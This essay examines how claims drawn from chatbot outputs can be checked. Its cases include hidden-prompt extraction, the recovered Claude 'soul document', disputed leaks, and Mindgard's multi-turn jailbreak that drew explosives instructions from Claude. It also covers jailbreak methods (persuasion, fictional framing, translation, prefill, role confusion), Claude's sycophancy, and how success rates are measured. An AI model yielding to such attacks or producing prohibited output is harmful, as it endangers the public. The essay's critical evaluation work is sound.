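Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or mirror their beliefs at the expense of accuracy. Andreacchi explains it before describing his tests and links it to training on human feedback. He says openly that he exploited it. A sycophantic model may reveal something true or make something up, but he focuses mainly on the first possibility and treats sycophancy as a way to extract information.

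Testers can check many of the secrets they get out of a chatbot. They can try a password, for example, to see if it works. But if a chatbot writes that it is open to working with another AI, they have no similar test, so they can't tell whether they have uncovered an attitude or received a polite answer.

The subject of a conversation affects how sycophantic Claude is. Willison (2026) quotes figures from an Anthropic study of chats in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the chats overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't cover conversations about Claude's own nature. The rate may be high there too, because the model has few facts to contradict the user with, but this is a guess.

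Sycophancy probably matters most in the claims about collaboration. At Andreacchi's request, Claude 1 told Claude 2 that it was a more capable version of Claude 2 with access to tools, and asked what Claude 2 would like to do with this knowledge. Andreacchi reports that Claude 2 was open to collaboration and "unbothered" by the idea of another AI system intercepting its messages. An agreeable chatbot would very likely answer the same way.

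Anthropic's instructions also encouraged calm, willing replies. In the Sonnet 4 prompt, the company told Claude to treat innocuous questions about its preferences as hypothetical, and not to mention that it was doing so. In the prompts for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, it also asked for "curiosity and equanimity rather than distress" about Claude's nature. If Claude 2 received instructions like these, it would have replied calmly and willingly whatever was happening inside the model.

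Andreacchi next had Claude 1 ask what the two could achieve together that neither could alone. Claude 2 suggested five areas, such as "iterative problem decomposition" and "data-rich analysis workflows". Andreacchi presents these as opportunities that exceed what a single Claude can do. But he had told Claude 1 not to carry out any of the tasks without permission, and he reports no trial of them, so the claim is based only on Claude 2's answer to a request for suggestions.

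In another exchange, Claude 1 concluded that communication ran only from itself to Claude 2. Andreacchi pointed out that answers were coming back, and Claude 1 changed course and sent Claude 2 more questions. Both were partly right, because Claude 2 could reply but could never start an exchange, which is normal for an API call. Claude 1 may have reconsidered the evidence or given way because the user objected. A single conversation's transcript would look much the same in both cases.

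### The checks against confabulation

Andreacchi took the risk of confabulation seriously and tried to rule it out, first by repeating the test in separate chats. He admits that he "wasn't sure what to believe", quotes several of his prompts in full and links to a collection of transcripts.

He doesn't say how many chats there were or how many produced a second Claude. He argues that the chats were unlikely to contaminate each other because Claude had no memory across conversations at the time. Whether that was true may depend on when the chats took place and which subscription he had. Anthropic introduced recall of past chats for some paid plans on 11 August 2025, the day after DEF CON ended, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Claude can now remember past conversations*.

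Shared instructions are a bigger problem than memory. Each new chat presumably began with the same system prompt and tool instructions, so the chats were not independent even if they shared no memory. If Claude was paraphrasing its instructions in the first chat, it would paraphrase them again in the tenth. Repetition therefore supports the claim that the instructions existed but, as with Qwen's thousands of wrong "apple" answers, adds very little support for the claims about Claude 2's attitudes.

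After the first round, Andreacchi opened his chats by mentioning window.claude.complete. He reports that Claude 1 then concluded, without leading questions, that a second Claude existed. But the function's name is itself a strong hint, and its documented purpose is to send requests to Claude. A model with those instructions needed only to repeat them to reach that conclusion.

He also asked Claude 1 to make sure that it wasn't talking to itself in a hallucination, and Claude 1 ran code to find out. This could be a decent test of whether the function sent a request and got a reply, but it can't establish that the reply described Claude 2 correctly. Claude 1 also chose the test and interpreted the result, even though its own reliability was in doubt.

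Willison handled similar material differently. In September 2025 he asked Claude to describe a new environment in which it could run code, then checked each key detail against the displayed output of the relevant commands. In *Reverse engineering some updates to Claude* (2025), he had Claude recite its instructions for calling Anthropic's servers from an artifact. He suspected that Anthropic had replaced the browser's standard function for fetching data, so he checked Firefox's developer tools and saw that the function looked different from the one on other web pages.

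A model can repeat its instructions accurately and still be wrong about the system, because the instructions themselves can be wrong. The instructions for artifacts included a list of software libraries and a statement that no others would work. Willison had already used one that wasn't on the list, so the statement was false, even if a researcher could have extracted it word for word from a hundred separate chats.

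### A control that would have settled it

The most useful control would have been to ask the same questions, with the same empathetic remarks and encouragement, of a Claude that had no such function. Andreacchi could probably have done this himself, since users could switch the analysis tool and AI-powered artifacts on and off in Claude's settings. If Claude had still described a hidden partner with the function off, the story would have come from the conversation. If the partner had disappeared, that would have confirmed that Claude's account depended on the function or its instructions, but it would not have confirmed anything about Claude 2's beliefs.

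The SpecterOps researcher could have sent the questions put to Claude 2 straight to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's ordinary API, without Claude 1 in between. He could have run each question fifty times this way and fifty times through window.claude.complete, then compared how often the model agreed to collaborate. If the rates were similar, Claude 2's willingness would not be evidence of anything special about the supposed architecture. He could also have told the model that the other party was a person, a rival company's chatbot or a spreadsheet. If the model was just as willing to collaborate with a spreadsheet, its willingness probably didn't reflect a view about other Claudes.

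The claim about memory is even easier to test. One call can contain a random number, and the next can ask for it.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the post, and nobody appears to have published an independent check. Andreacchi doesn't mention reporting his findings to the company. On 5 November 2025, four months before SpecterOps published the post, Anthropic added a notice to *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* that it was replacing the tool, so his original tests would now be difficult to repeat.

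## Three apparent leaks of hidden text and how they turned out

If a chatbot prints what looks like a hidden document, someone with the original can compare the two. Nobody can make such a comparison for a "dual Claude". In three cases from 2025 and 2026, only the company running the model could compare the output with the original. Anthropic confirmed that Claude had reproduced a document from its training. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek dismissed a supposed leak as a hallucination. Google could not reproduce an output that may have been another customer's prompt, and that case remains unresolved.

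### Claude's "soul document"

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in late November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss tried to get it to print its system prompt. He was used to Claude models inventing sections of the prompt, but this time several outputs included a "soul_overview" section that seemed oddly specific. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only change he saw was one dropped parenthetical. As Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, Weiss then recovered about 14,000 tokens on the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. He concluded that the text was not in the system prompt and that Anthropic had used it in training.

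In comments on the forum LessWrong, Weiss described further checks. Another user had obtained a copy from a conversation that began differently, and some sections matched his word for word. Weiss also generated 20 short continuations past the document's apparent end, and these did not agree at all. This control showed that his set-up didn't produce agreement on just any text. However, part of the first sentence varied a lot between copies, and the versions from Anthropic's consumer app varied too much for him to rely on. He wrote that he could not rule out a "consistent hallucination", although he thought it unlikely.

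Willison had seen the document but waited for confirmation before writing about it. On 2 December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote that it was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". The training included supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. She added that the extracted copies weren't always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful". Anthropic's staff had nicknamed the original the "soul doc", which was easy to use in headlines. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* said "Sort of" in answer to whether a chatbot has a soul, then explained that AI models don't have souls.

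Anthropic published the full text of *Claude's Constitution* on 21 January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) treated this as the official release of the document Weiss had found. But the published text has more than 35,000 tokens, well over twice the length of the extract. Hillebrandt, an outside reader who compared the two, found them quite different and suspected that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on the shorter one. Publication supports Askell's account in general, but outsiders still can't check the extract line by line against the version Anthropic used.

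### What repetition can show

Matching copies are evidence of memorised text because a model that samples its words has many chances to write something else. Suppose a model inventing a passage has a 99% chance at each token of picking the same one as last time. The chance that a second copy matches all 1,000 tokens of the first is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If the model has memorised the passage, nearly every token is close to certain, so the copies should match.

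The small differences between Weiss's copies also suggest that the model was recalling the text. Each token depends on the text before it, so an invented passage tends to diverge further once a few words change. In Weiss's copies, the rest of a paragraph usually stayed the same even when its opening sentence varied.

This reasoning doesn't hold at a temperature of zero, where a model can repeat invented text almost as reliably as memorised text. The other user's copy is therefore better evidence than ten regenerations of one response, because a different starting conversation would probably have changed invented text.

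In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question ten times. They grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and about 2.3 when they all differ. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and warn that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

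In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in its default reply and in 15 further samples. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions, the entropy method ranked inconsistent errors above correct answers 88% of the time, but it ranked self-consistent errors above correct answers only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

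A second model can expose many of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. But comparing models doesn't help much with a supposed secret document, because text that no other company's model produces could be either a genuine private document or one model's invention.

Models from different companies can also make up the same thing. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) had five recent models write code and found 104 names of non-existent software packages that all five produced. Churilov could check the names against public registries of real packages, but his first count was still 127, including 26 names from correct code in which a real package goes by another name.

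Repetition is stronger evidence in Weiss's case mainly because the text is so long. At the same 99% chance per token, a five-token answer comes back unchanged 95% of the time, whether or not it is true. A made-up package name or a single number can easily repeat, but thousands of tokens rarely would unless the model had memorised them. Even then, repetition can't show who wrote the text, because the model could have memorised a hoax or an old leaked prompt that somebody posted online.

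### Why reciting a document is recall

Training on the document was enough to make Claude recite the description of its values that Weiss extracted, so the recitation isn't introspection. Claude could have recited the text just as well if the training had failed to give it any of those values. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the post announcing the published version, warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Finding out whether Claude has the values would require testing its behaviour.

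Language models often recite training material. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open models readily reproduce examples from the later stages of training, including maths exercises. Reciting a maths exercise is not evidence of self-knowledge.

Their results also show that a recitation can be real and still contain errors. OLMo 2 13B produced a multiple-choice question with the same problem and correct answer as one in its training data, but with different numbers in all four wrong options. The researchers estimate that a search for near-exact wording would have undercounted the recited material at least tenfold. So Askell's caution about accuracy matters to anyone who quotes a single sentence or figure from an extract.

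Weiss also reported that Claude "knew" which section of the document came last. This too can be recall, as when someone who has memorized a poem knows where it ends. The 20 continuations that disagreed past that point are better evidence of where the text stopped, because they don't depend on asking Claude.

### DeepSeek's denial

Much less is public about the DeepSeek case. The company's reply appears in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from a US-funded body that collects reports of security flaws. Someone had submitted an example that appeared to contain internal parameters and a system prompt. DeepSeek replied on 27 March 2025 that, after "internal discussions", it had determined that both were hallucinations and that no information had leaked. The notice mentions statements from "various affected vendors"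 but lists only DeepSeek's. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X had sent none.

The denial is plausible. Weiss was used to Claude models making up parts of their system prompts, and a DeepSeek model could do the same. DeepSeek also conceded that the example was a jailbreak, so it did admit that something had gone wrong. But the notice doesn't reproduce the disputed text, and DeepSeek's statement neither quotes the real system prompt nor mentions comparing the two. A comparison would probably have taken minutes, and it might have shown that the text mixed real instructions with invented ones.

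People who collect leaked system prompts face this problem constantly. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 88 prompts for commercial AI products from six public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. The collectors told them that they extract a prompt several times in separate chats to check that it stays the same. Lin and colleagues also looked for each product's prompt in the other collections. They found a counterpart for 50 of the 88, and 22 of these overlapped by more than 70%. For the 38 without a counterpart, they had only the collectors' checks.

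Where copies differed, the researchers mostly blamed different extraction dates or different amounts of included material, such as tool descriptions. These explanations are reasonable, but they mean that disagreement hardly counts against a prompt, even though agreement counts in its favour. Copies could also agree because collectors copied one another, or because the model invented the same text for everyone. Lin and colleagues accept that they "cannot perfectly verify" that the prompts match what the companies use. Comparing the leaked Claude prompts with the ones Anthropic publishes would be a stricter test, and would give at least a rough error rate for extraction.

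### hCaptcha and the Gemini notebook

hCaptcha, a company that sells tools for telling people from bots, investigated whether Google's Gemini API had returned another customer's prompt. Its post, hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026), leaves the question open. The researchers had deliberately triggered an error and received what looked like part of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code with its results. In the notebook, someone was training a program to sort 50,000 film reviews into positive and negative ones.

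hCaptcha's tests had contained nothing about programming, so the notebook wasn't an obvious continuation of the input. The researchers also searched online for its distinctive passages and found no identical text. But their own analysis lists several signs of invention:

- The code imports a tool from a module that doesn't exist.
- It prints the size of a table that would take up about 47 gigabytes, and reports running out of memory only later.
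- It gives an accuracy score for a model whose training had apparently failed.

However, hCaptcha notes that people edit notebooks after running them and paste together pieces from different runs. The notebook can't have run as printed, but its errors don't establish where it came from, since a customer could have pasted in faulty code from another chatbot. The failed search doesn't rule out memorised training data either, because Barbero and colleagues found that models often change details when they recite.

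Repeating the test is less informative here than it was for Weiss. A bug that mixes up customers' data may depend on two requests arriving at the wrong moment, so a real leak might appear once and never again. If the same notebook had come back every time, memorised text would be the more likely explanation. Google could not reproduce the bug and eventually concluded that the output might be a hallucination, which hCaptcha accepts as possible. But a hallucination and a rare leak would both be hard to reproduce.

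Leaks between customers do happen. Google Cloud disclosed in its *Security bulletins* (2025) that on 23 September 2025 it had discovered a fault that sent some customers' AI responses to the wrong recipients. Some of its internal proxies, which pass traffic between customers and models, had mishandled one type of web request, so the response to one request was sent as the answer to the next. The fault affected other developers' models, including Claude, but not Google's own Gemini. This incident makes hCaptcha's suspicion more reasonable, but it doesn't show that the notebook was a leak.

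In June 2026, users of Anthropic's API reported receiving answers to other people's prompts. cside, a company that sells browser monitoring, noted in its blog post *AI API security* (2026) that Anthropic had logged only "elevated errors" and had not confirmed a leak.

### What only the company can check

hCaptcha points out that Google could investigate the notebook far more easily than an outsider could. Its error logs might show what had failed, and it probably stores customers' prompts or their hashes (short fingerprints that a program computes from a text). A search could then show whether any customer had sent the notebook. Hashes alone might not be enough, because hCaptcha received only part of a notebook and a partial text has a different hash from the whole. hCaptcha doesn't report whether Google made such a search.

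Checking Weiss's extract the same way would mean searching Anthropic's training files. Barbero and colleagues could search their models' training data themselves because they chose models whose developers publish it, but Weiss had to rely on Askell's word.

A hallucination is less embarrassing for DeepSeek or Google than a leak, so their explanations need more support than a bare statement. Anthropic had less reason to confirm Weiss's find, although Weiss thought the document reflected well on the company. Its confirmation is more credible because a named employee gave specific details about the training and Anthropic published a related text seven weeks later.

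A company could make its claims easier to check without publishing everything immediately. Churilov recorded a hash of his analysis plan before he ran his final checks, so readers can confirm that the plan he later released is the same one. A company could likewise record a hash of each new system prompt and release the text later. Until then, the hash would be little help to someone with an imperfect extract, because omitting even one parenthetical changes the hash completely. Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review system prompts in confidence before release. These auditors could also tell the public whether a disputed extract was genuine.

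## The report that Claude was "gaslit", and how attacks get their names

In May 2026 The Verge reported that Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, had led Claude Sonnet 4.5 into prohibited output in one conversation of about 25 turns. Mindgard's own account, *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, includes screenshots, which are decent evidence that Claude produced the text. It is harder to support the claims built on that evidence: that Claude doubted itself, that it tried to please the tester, and that it has a psychological profile testers can read. Calling Claude "gaslit" presupposes the first claim, because gaslighting people means making them distrust their own memory or senses by lying to them.

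### What one conversation supports

The conversation shows that Claude does not always refuse to produce prohibited material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for this model describes "a very wide range of evaluations" of its safety, but Mindgard still found a way to elicit such material after those evaluations.

Mindgard's report gives almost no evidence of how often the attack works. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate from 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. That range assumes there was only one attempt. Mindgard reports no repeats and gives no count of failed conversations, and even a rare output will appear after enough tries.

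No check by Anthropic has supplied the missing evidence. Mindgard began its audit on 6 February and found the flaw the next day, but waited ten weeks to report it. On 17 April it wrote to the address on Anthropic's disclosure page and got a reply about appealing an account ban. Mindgard asked Anthropic to pass the report to the right team, wrote again on 22 April to say it would publish, and did so on 5 May, 18 days after its first email.

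Mindgard's tester puts "psychological" in quotation marks and asks readers not to take it as a claim that Claude is conscious. Yet the same article describes Claude as feeling humble, turning "vindictive" in earlier tests and suffering from "delusions of self-preservation". A month later, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 ran a popular-science piece on the attack, *你忽悠AI 的样子，颇有你老板忽悠你时的风采* (2026), whose title means roughly "The way you con an AI is a lot like the way your boss cons you". Despite the tester's caveat, the piece states as fact that Claude instantly falls into self-doubt. The site's social media headline for it begins "Research shows", although the research on Claude was one conversation.

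### What the reasoning trace adds

Mindgard's main evidence that Claude doubted itself is the text in its thinking panel. The tester had told Claude something false that it had no way to check. In that text, Claude listed possible explanations, including a filter on its output that it didn't know about, and called this "a humbling moment". Much later it wrote, "I genuinely don't know what I'm capable of anymore."

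The trace shows that the false statement had become a premise for later text, which a reader of the answers alone could only have guessed. But the reasoning was fairly sound given that premise, since Claude can't see the user's screen and companies do filter what their models produce. A calm engineer given the same false report might have written the same list.

"Doubt" can also mean lowered confidence, which researchers can measure. They could stop many copies of the conversation at the same point, ask each copy how likely it is that Claude can do some harmless task, and compare the answers with those from copies that never received the false statement. Claude's wording alone is a poor substitute for this measurement. In Ferrara's experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, the model's confidence changed while its stated answer stayed the same, and the reverse could presumably happen too.

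Claude may not have written everything in the panel. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models in 2025, it had a smaller model summarise the longest traces, about 5% of the total, according to the system card that Willison quotes. Sonnet 4.5 is a later model, and its panel may have worked differently. But Mindgard noticed that at the final step the panel showed a refusal instead of a summary of what Claude was planning. The answer still came through, so the turn that led to the headline has no trace.

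Raw reasoning traces can look quite unlike the polished prose in Mindgard's screenshots. In August 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several companies' commercial models. A sample from GPT-5.5, recorded while it was designing a web page, includes the sentence "Need maybe not need," from which it would be hard to infer a mood.

Mindgard mentions in passing that Claude's trace described the tester's requests as "legitimate research". If the panel does record motives, this phrase suggests that Claude misjudged who was asking and why, and a model could make that mistake without wanting anyone's approval.

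### The same output without the feelings

The rival reading is that the output followed from the text of the conversation. After 20 turns in which a chatbot explores its own limits with an appreciative researcher, the most likely continuation is more exploration. A model trained on human writing will produce expressions of doubt and gratitude because they fit such a conversation.

A study that treated chatbots as therapy clients shows how much the setting can shape what a model says about itself. *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models described their training as a chaotic childhood, their safety tuning as punishment by parents and red-teaming as betrayal. The facts about training were roughly right, but the story around them is what one would expect to hear in a therapist's office. A job interview would probably have produced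 a different story.

Attributing Claude's compliance to the context doesn't rule out an internal state, because everything a language model does follows from its context. The context might cause something in the activations that works like doubt, and this might weaken the refusals. The two sides disagree about whether that happened, and researchers with access to the activations could test it. They would look for a direction in the activations that tracks expressions of doubt, remove it, and see whether the refusals came back. If Claude complied just as readily without it, the doubt was not what weakened the refusals.

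Anthropic has done something similar for a broader trait. eWEEK covered the work under the headline *Anthropic Uncovers AI Personality Crisis as Models Secretly Switch Identities*, but the article describes a measured scale, the "Assistant Axis", with helpful roles such as consultant and reviewer at one end and fantastical characters at the other. Pushing a model towards the assistant end reinforced helpful behaviour, while pushing it away made it more inclined to identify as something else. Models that drifted away from the assistant end were also more likely to behave harmfully. A model's position on this scale is the closest thing so far to a readable psychological profile, and researchers can record it at each turn and change it.

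### Do psychological terms help testers?

Peter Garraghan, who founded Mindgard, defends the vocabulary by arguing that models have something like psychological profiles, and that thinking in those terms helps testers predict what a model will do. He could be right even if Claude feels nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. His example was a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the program contained that thought, but hearing the remark would still help an opponent predict how the program would play.

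Researchers at the AI coding company Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and take shortcuts as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once, and sometimes when it had plenty of room left. They called this "context anxiety", according to Fortune (2025). The shortcuts stopped when they turned on a mode with space for a million tokens and used no more than 200,000 of them.

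The name "anxiety" is memorable, and the prediction behind it was good. But Cognition had also reported that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and an engineer can work out from that what to change and roughly by how much. The name might equally have led an engineer to try reassuring the model.

Mindgard's own theory is weaker. The company's tester blames Anthropic for telling Claude that it deserves respect. But the same tester had earlier found that disrespect made Claude spiteful and paranoid, whereas in this conversation respect supposedly led it astray. The theory was useful in suggesting an attack that then worked. But if insults and admiration both cause trouble, Mindgard should specify some treatment that doesn't. Otherwise, no result could count against the theory.

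Mindgard also didn't isolate the cause its theory depends on. The tester attributes the lines about respect to Claude's constitution, then introduces them as "the system instruction", but the constitution is a training document. Anthropic published it four months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, and it isn't clear which version, if any, shaped that model. If the lines were in the system prompt, their effect would be easy to test by running the conversation through the API without them.

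The claim that Claude "tried to please" is easier to test, because Anthropic has measured sycophancy through observable behavior. Its study of personal-guidance chats, which Willison quotes, used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. A judge can score each of these from a transcript without knowing what Claude wants. Mindgard could have scored its conversation the same way and checked whether refusals declined as sycophancy rose.

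The best support for Garraghan comes from attacks based on research into human persuasion, which Yi Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Persuasion scored highest under one automatic judge but near the bottom under another. Ideas from psychology can evidently produce attacks that work, which is unsurprising because the models are trained on text in which people persuade one another. We can't tell from this whether the model has been persuaded or is continuing a familiar kind of exchange.

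A direct test of Garraghan's claim would have two groups of testers read unfinished transcripts and predict whether the model would refuse in its next reply. One group would use psychological profiles, and the other would use only plain features, such as how many earlier requests the model had refused. If the first group predicted more accurately on models that neither group had seen before, that would justify using the psychological vocabulary. Mindgard's report contains no predictions recorded in advance.

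### How attacks get their names

Ordinary software flaws have official names that few people remember. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of a large share of the web's secure servers, is officially CVE-2014-0160. The Finnish firm Codenomicon, one of two teams that found it, gave it the name, a logo of a bleeding heart and a website. These helped reach people who had servers to fix but never read security bulletins. Other researchers noticed the publicity this brought Codenomicon. Names such as Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown followed, and some much less important flaws were given logos too.

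In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center tried to give security flaws memorable names without the marketing. Its Vulnonym project used a bot to give each new CVE number a neutral name, made of an adjective and a noun. Finders had no say in the name, so they couldn't use it to exaggerate how serious a flaw was. Researchers kept naming their own discoveries anyway. A random name is easier to remember than a number, but it brings the finder no credit and gives no hint of what the flaw does.

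Informal names matter more for attacks on language models. A CVE number usually identifies a flaw in a particular product, whereas "prompt injection" covers a class of attacks on many products. The non-profit MITRE lists that class in its catalogue of software weaknesses as "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", but this official title is unlikely to come into common use.

Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, after the engineer Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter. Willison modelled the name on SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs it as part of the command. The name describes the structure of the problem, trusted and untrusted text joined in one string, and it let developers who had seen different cases discuss them as the same problem. It also determined who got the credit.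 Few people remember that the start-up Preamble had reported the same weakness to OpenAI months earlier as "command injection".

Even the careful name "prompt injection" can suggest that the attack can be prevented like SQL injection, which programmers stop by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no reliable equivalent, and in December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the comparison could mislead people into expecting one.

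Many later names describe a mind instead of a program:

- **"Gaslighting".** The psychologist Luke Bölling used it before Mindgard did. According to heise online's *New LLM jailbreak*, one of the models involved was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the reporters got past models' safeguards themselves in two cases. That makes the older, less famous report the better-checked one.
- **"Hypnotize".** Xuan Li and colleagues put this in the title of their 2023 paper on DeepInception. The method places a request inside a science-fiction story, and people had been using role-play to get around refusals well before that.
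- **"Self-persuasion".** 虎嗅网 gives this attack an average success rate of 84% without explaining who or what did the scoring.
- **"Intrinsic kill switch".** This is the security firm CrowdStrike's phrase for something it saw in a DeepSeek model, and it suggests that somebody installed a switch.

The hypnosis example shows both of the usual problems with these names. The name makes an old trick look new, so readers overestimate how many separate weaknesses there are. It also implies an explanation that nobody has tested. A developer who believes that a model is hypnotised will look for a way to prevent hypnosis, when the problem may be that the model's training on refusals included too little fiction.

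Names that describe an attack's text avoid most of this. Willison was pleased to learn from the Claude 4 system card that a technique he had long used was called an "assistant–prefill attack". The name describes what the attacker does without implying why it works.

A loose name can have consequences outside research. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak" of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report behind the order, said experts had asked the model to fix faulty code, then used several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the repairs. She said the model had worked as intended. Dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the government's action could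 weaken US cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The label "jailbreak" had some basis, because Fable had first refused a request to review the same code for security problems. Whether the second request was a jailbreak depends on whether Anthropic had trained the model to refuse to find flaws at all, or only to refuse to help people exploit them. Calling it a jailbreak obscured that question for people who had to make a decision quickly.

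### "Role confusion", a name with a test behind it

In 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a different kind of name, "role confusion". Chat software tags each piece of text with its role, such as the operator's instructions, the user's words or the model's own reasoning. Developers hope the model will give each piece the authority its tag implies. The researchers argue that models instead judge a passage's role largely by its style, and they use the name for the resulting errors.

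"Confusion" is a psychological word too, but the researchers' explanation makes a prediction that could have failed. If style determines the role, then rewriting an attack in another style should weaken it even when the meaning and the tags stay the same. The researchers tried this, and the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, as Willison reports. A theory that the model wanted to please, or had lost confidence in itself, gives no reason to expect so large a drop from a change that human readers would barely notice.

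Rewriting can alter more than style, so the experiment alone doesn't settle the matter, and the remaining 10% needs some other explanation. But developers now know to work on getting models to rely on the tags, and they can measure whether they are succeeding.

The press coverage reintroduced mental language. In the headline of James (2026), *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine*, the chatbots give way as long as they "believe" that the user is wearing a green shirt. The shirt was an arbitrary detail in one of the researchers' examples. The summary supplied with the article correctly reports that models judge a prompt's authority "by how it sounds, not where it comes from".

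### What a rate requires

To measure how often Claude gives in to the treatment Mindgard describes, a researcher would first have to define an attempt. Mindgard's tester improvised, so each of the roughly 25 turns depended on the reply before it. Another model could play the tester in several hundred new conversations under fixed instructions. A second set of conversations, of the same length, would leave out the emotional language, and a third would only repeat plain requests. Without those comparisons, a high rate might be due to persistence rather than the emotional language.

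Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to comply. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without using any attack. On the first try, none of their three automatic judges counted any successes. When the model answered each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, the judges found at least one success for 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests, respectively. One of the researchers informally reviewed the answers and put the figure at about 42%.

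Those judges were a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the model Qwen3-30B following written criteria on whether an answer is specific and convincing. In the main experiment the team tried each attack on 50 requests and three models, or 150 cases. The choice of judge changed the results completely:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with criteria |
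|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 144 (96.0%) | 94 (62.7%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 99 (66.0%) | 0 (0%) | 56 (37.3%) |
| Persuasion | 93 (62.0%) | 10 (6.7%) | 79 (52.7%) |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks when scored by the phrase search and worst when scored by Qwen3. Much of the gap came from replies that contained neither a refusal nor any help. For Vicuna, one of the models, the team read the 50 replies its scoring software had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

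The 96.0% is clearly far too high, but the correct number is unknown. Qwen3's 2.7% can't be assumed correct, because Qwen3 was stricter than the classifier only for some attacks. The classifier rejected all of DeepInception's replies, while Qwen3 accepted more than a third of them. Nobody had checked Qwen3's verdicts against human readers' on this material, and Qwen3 had also written the persuasive prompts whose results it later scored.

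An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 variants of one attack on Mistral 7B. The best variant succeeded on 81% of 100 requests, but the average across variants was about 16%. The paper measures this gap as (best − mean) / best, which is 0.80 here and would be zero if every variant did equally well. Reporting only the 81% would exaggerate how well the attack usually works. It would also understate the danger from an attacker who tries many variants, because every one of the 100 requests succeeded in at least one.

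Mindgard's follow-up to the Claude report has a more basic problem, which is that it combines results from two different tests. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that eight of ten chatbots gave advice on planning school shootings, with Claude and Snapchat's chatbot as the exceptions. Mindgard then got such advice from those two and announced that it could "complete the set", for a total of ten out of ten. But it had jailbroken Claude first, so its results and the earlier eight measure different things, and the combined total measures neither. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to a drug trial that compares one group's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate, a flaw that adding more patients wouldn't fix.

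### Cisco's 50 prompts and the government's test of DeepSeek

In January 2025, days after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had become world news, Cisco published a safety test of it. Researchers took 50 harmful prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection, and applied an automated jailbreak. All 50 attacks succeeded. Many news stories correctly reported that DeepSeek had failed every test. Fewer focused on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, for which Cisco reported an attack success rate of 96%, or 48 of 50.

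A gap of two prompts is too small to rank the models. If they were equally vulnerable and two of the 100 attacks failed, both failures would be on the same model about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's true rate runs from about 93% to 100%, and almost all of it lies within Llama's, which runs from about 86% to 99.5%.

A larger sample could have distinguished them. If the true rates were 100% and 96%, a test with 150 prompts would produce about six failed attacks, all on Llama. If the models were equally vulnerable, all six failures would fall on the same model only once in 32 times. Cisco's test was large enough to detect bigger differences, however. Attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded with 26% of the prompts, or 13 of 50, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 13 and 50.

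Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised its safety. Llama scored nearly the same without those methods, which may count against this explanation. The test used only one jailbreak method, so another might have ranked the models differently.

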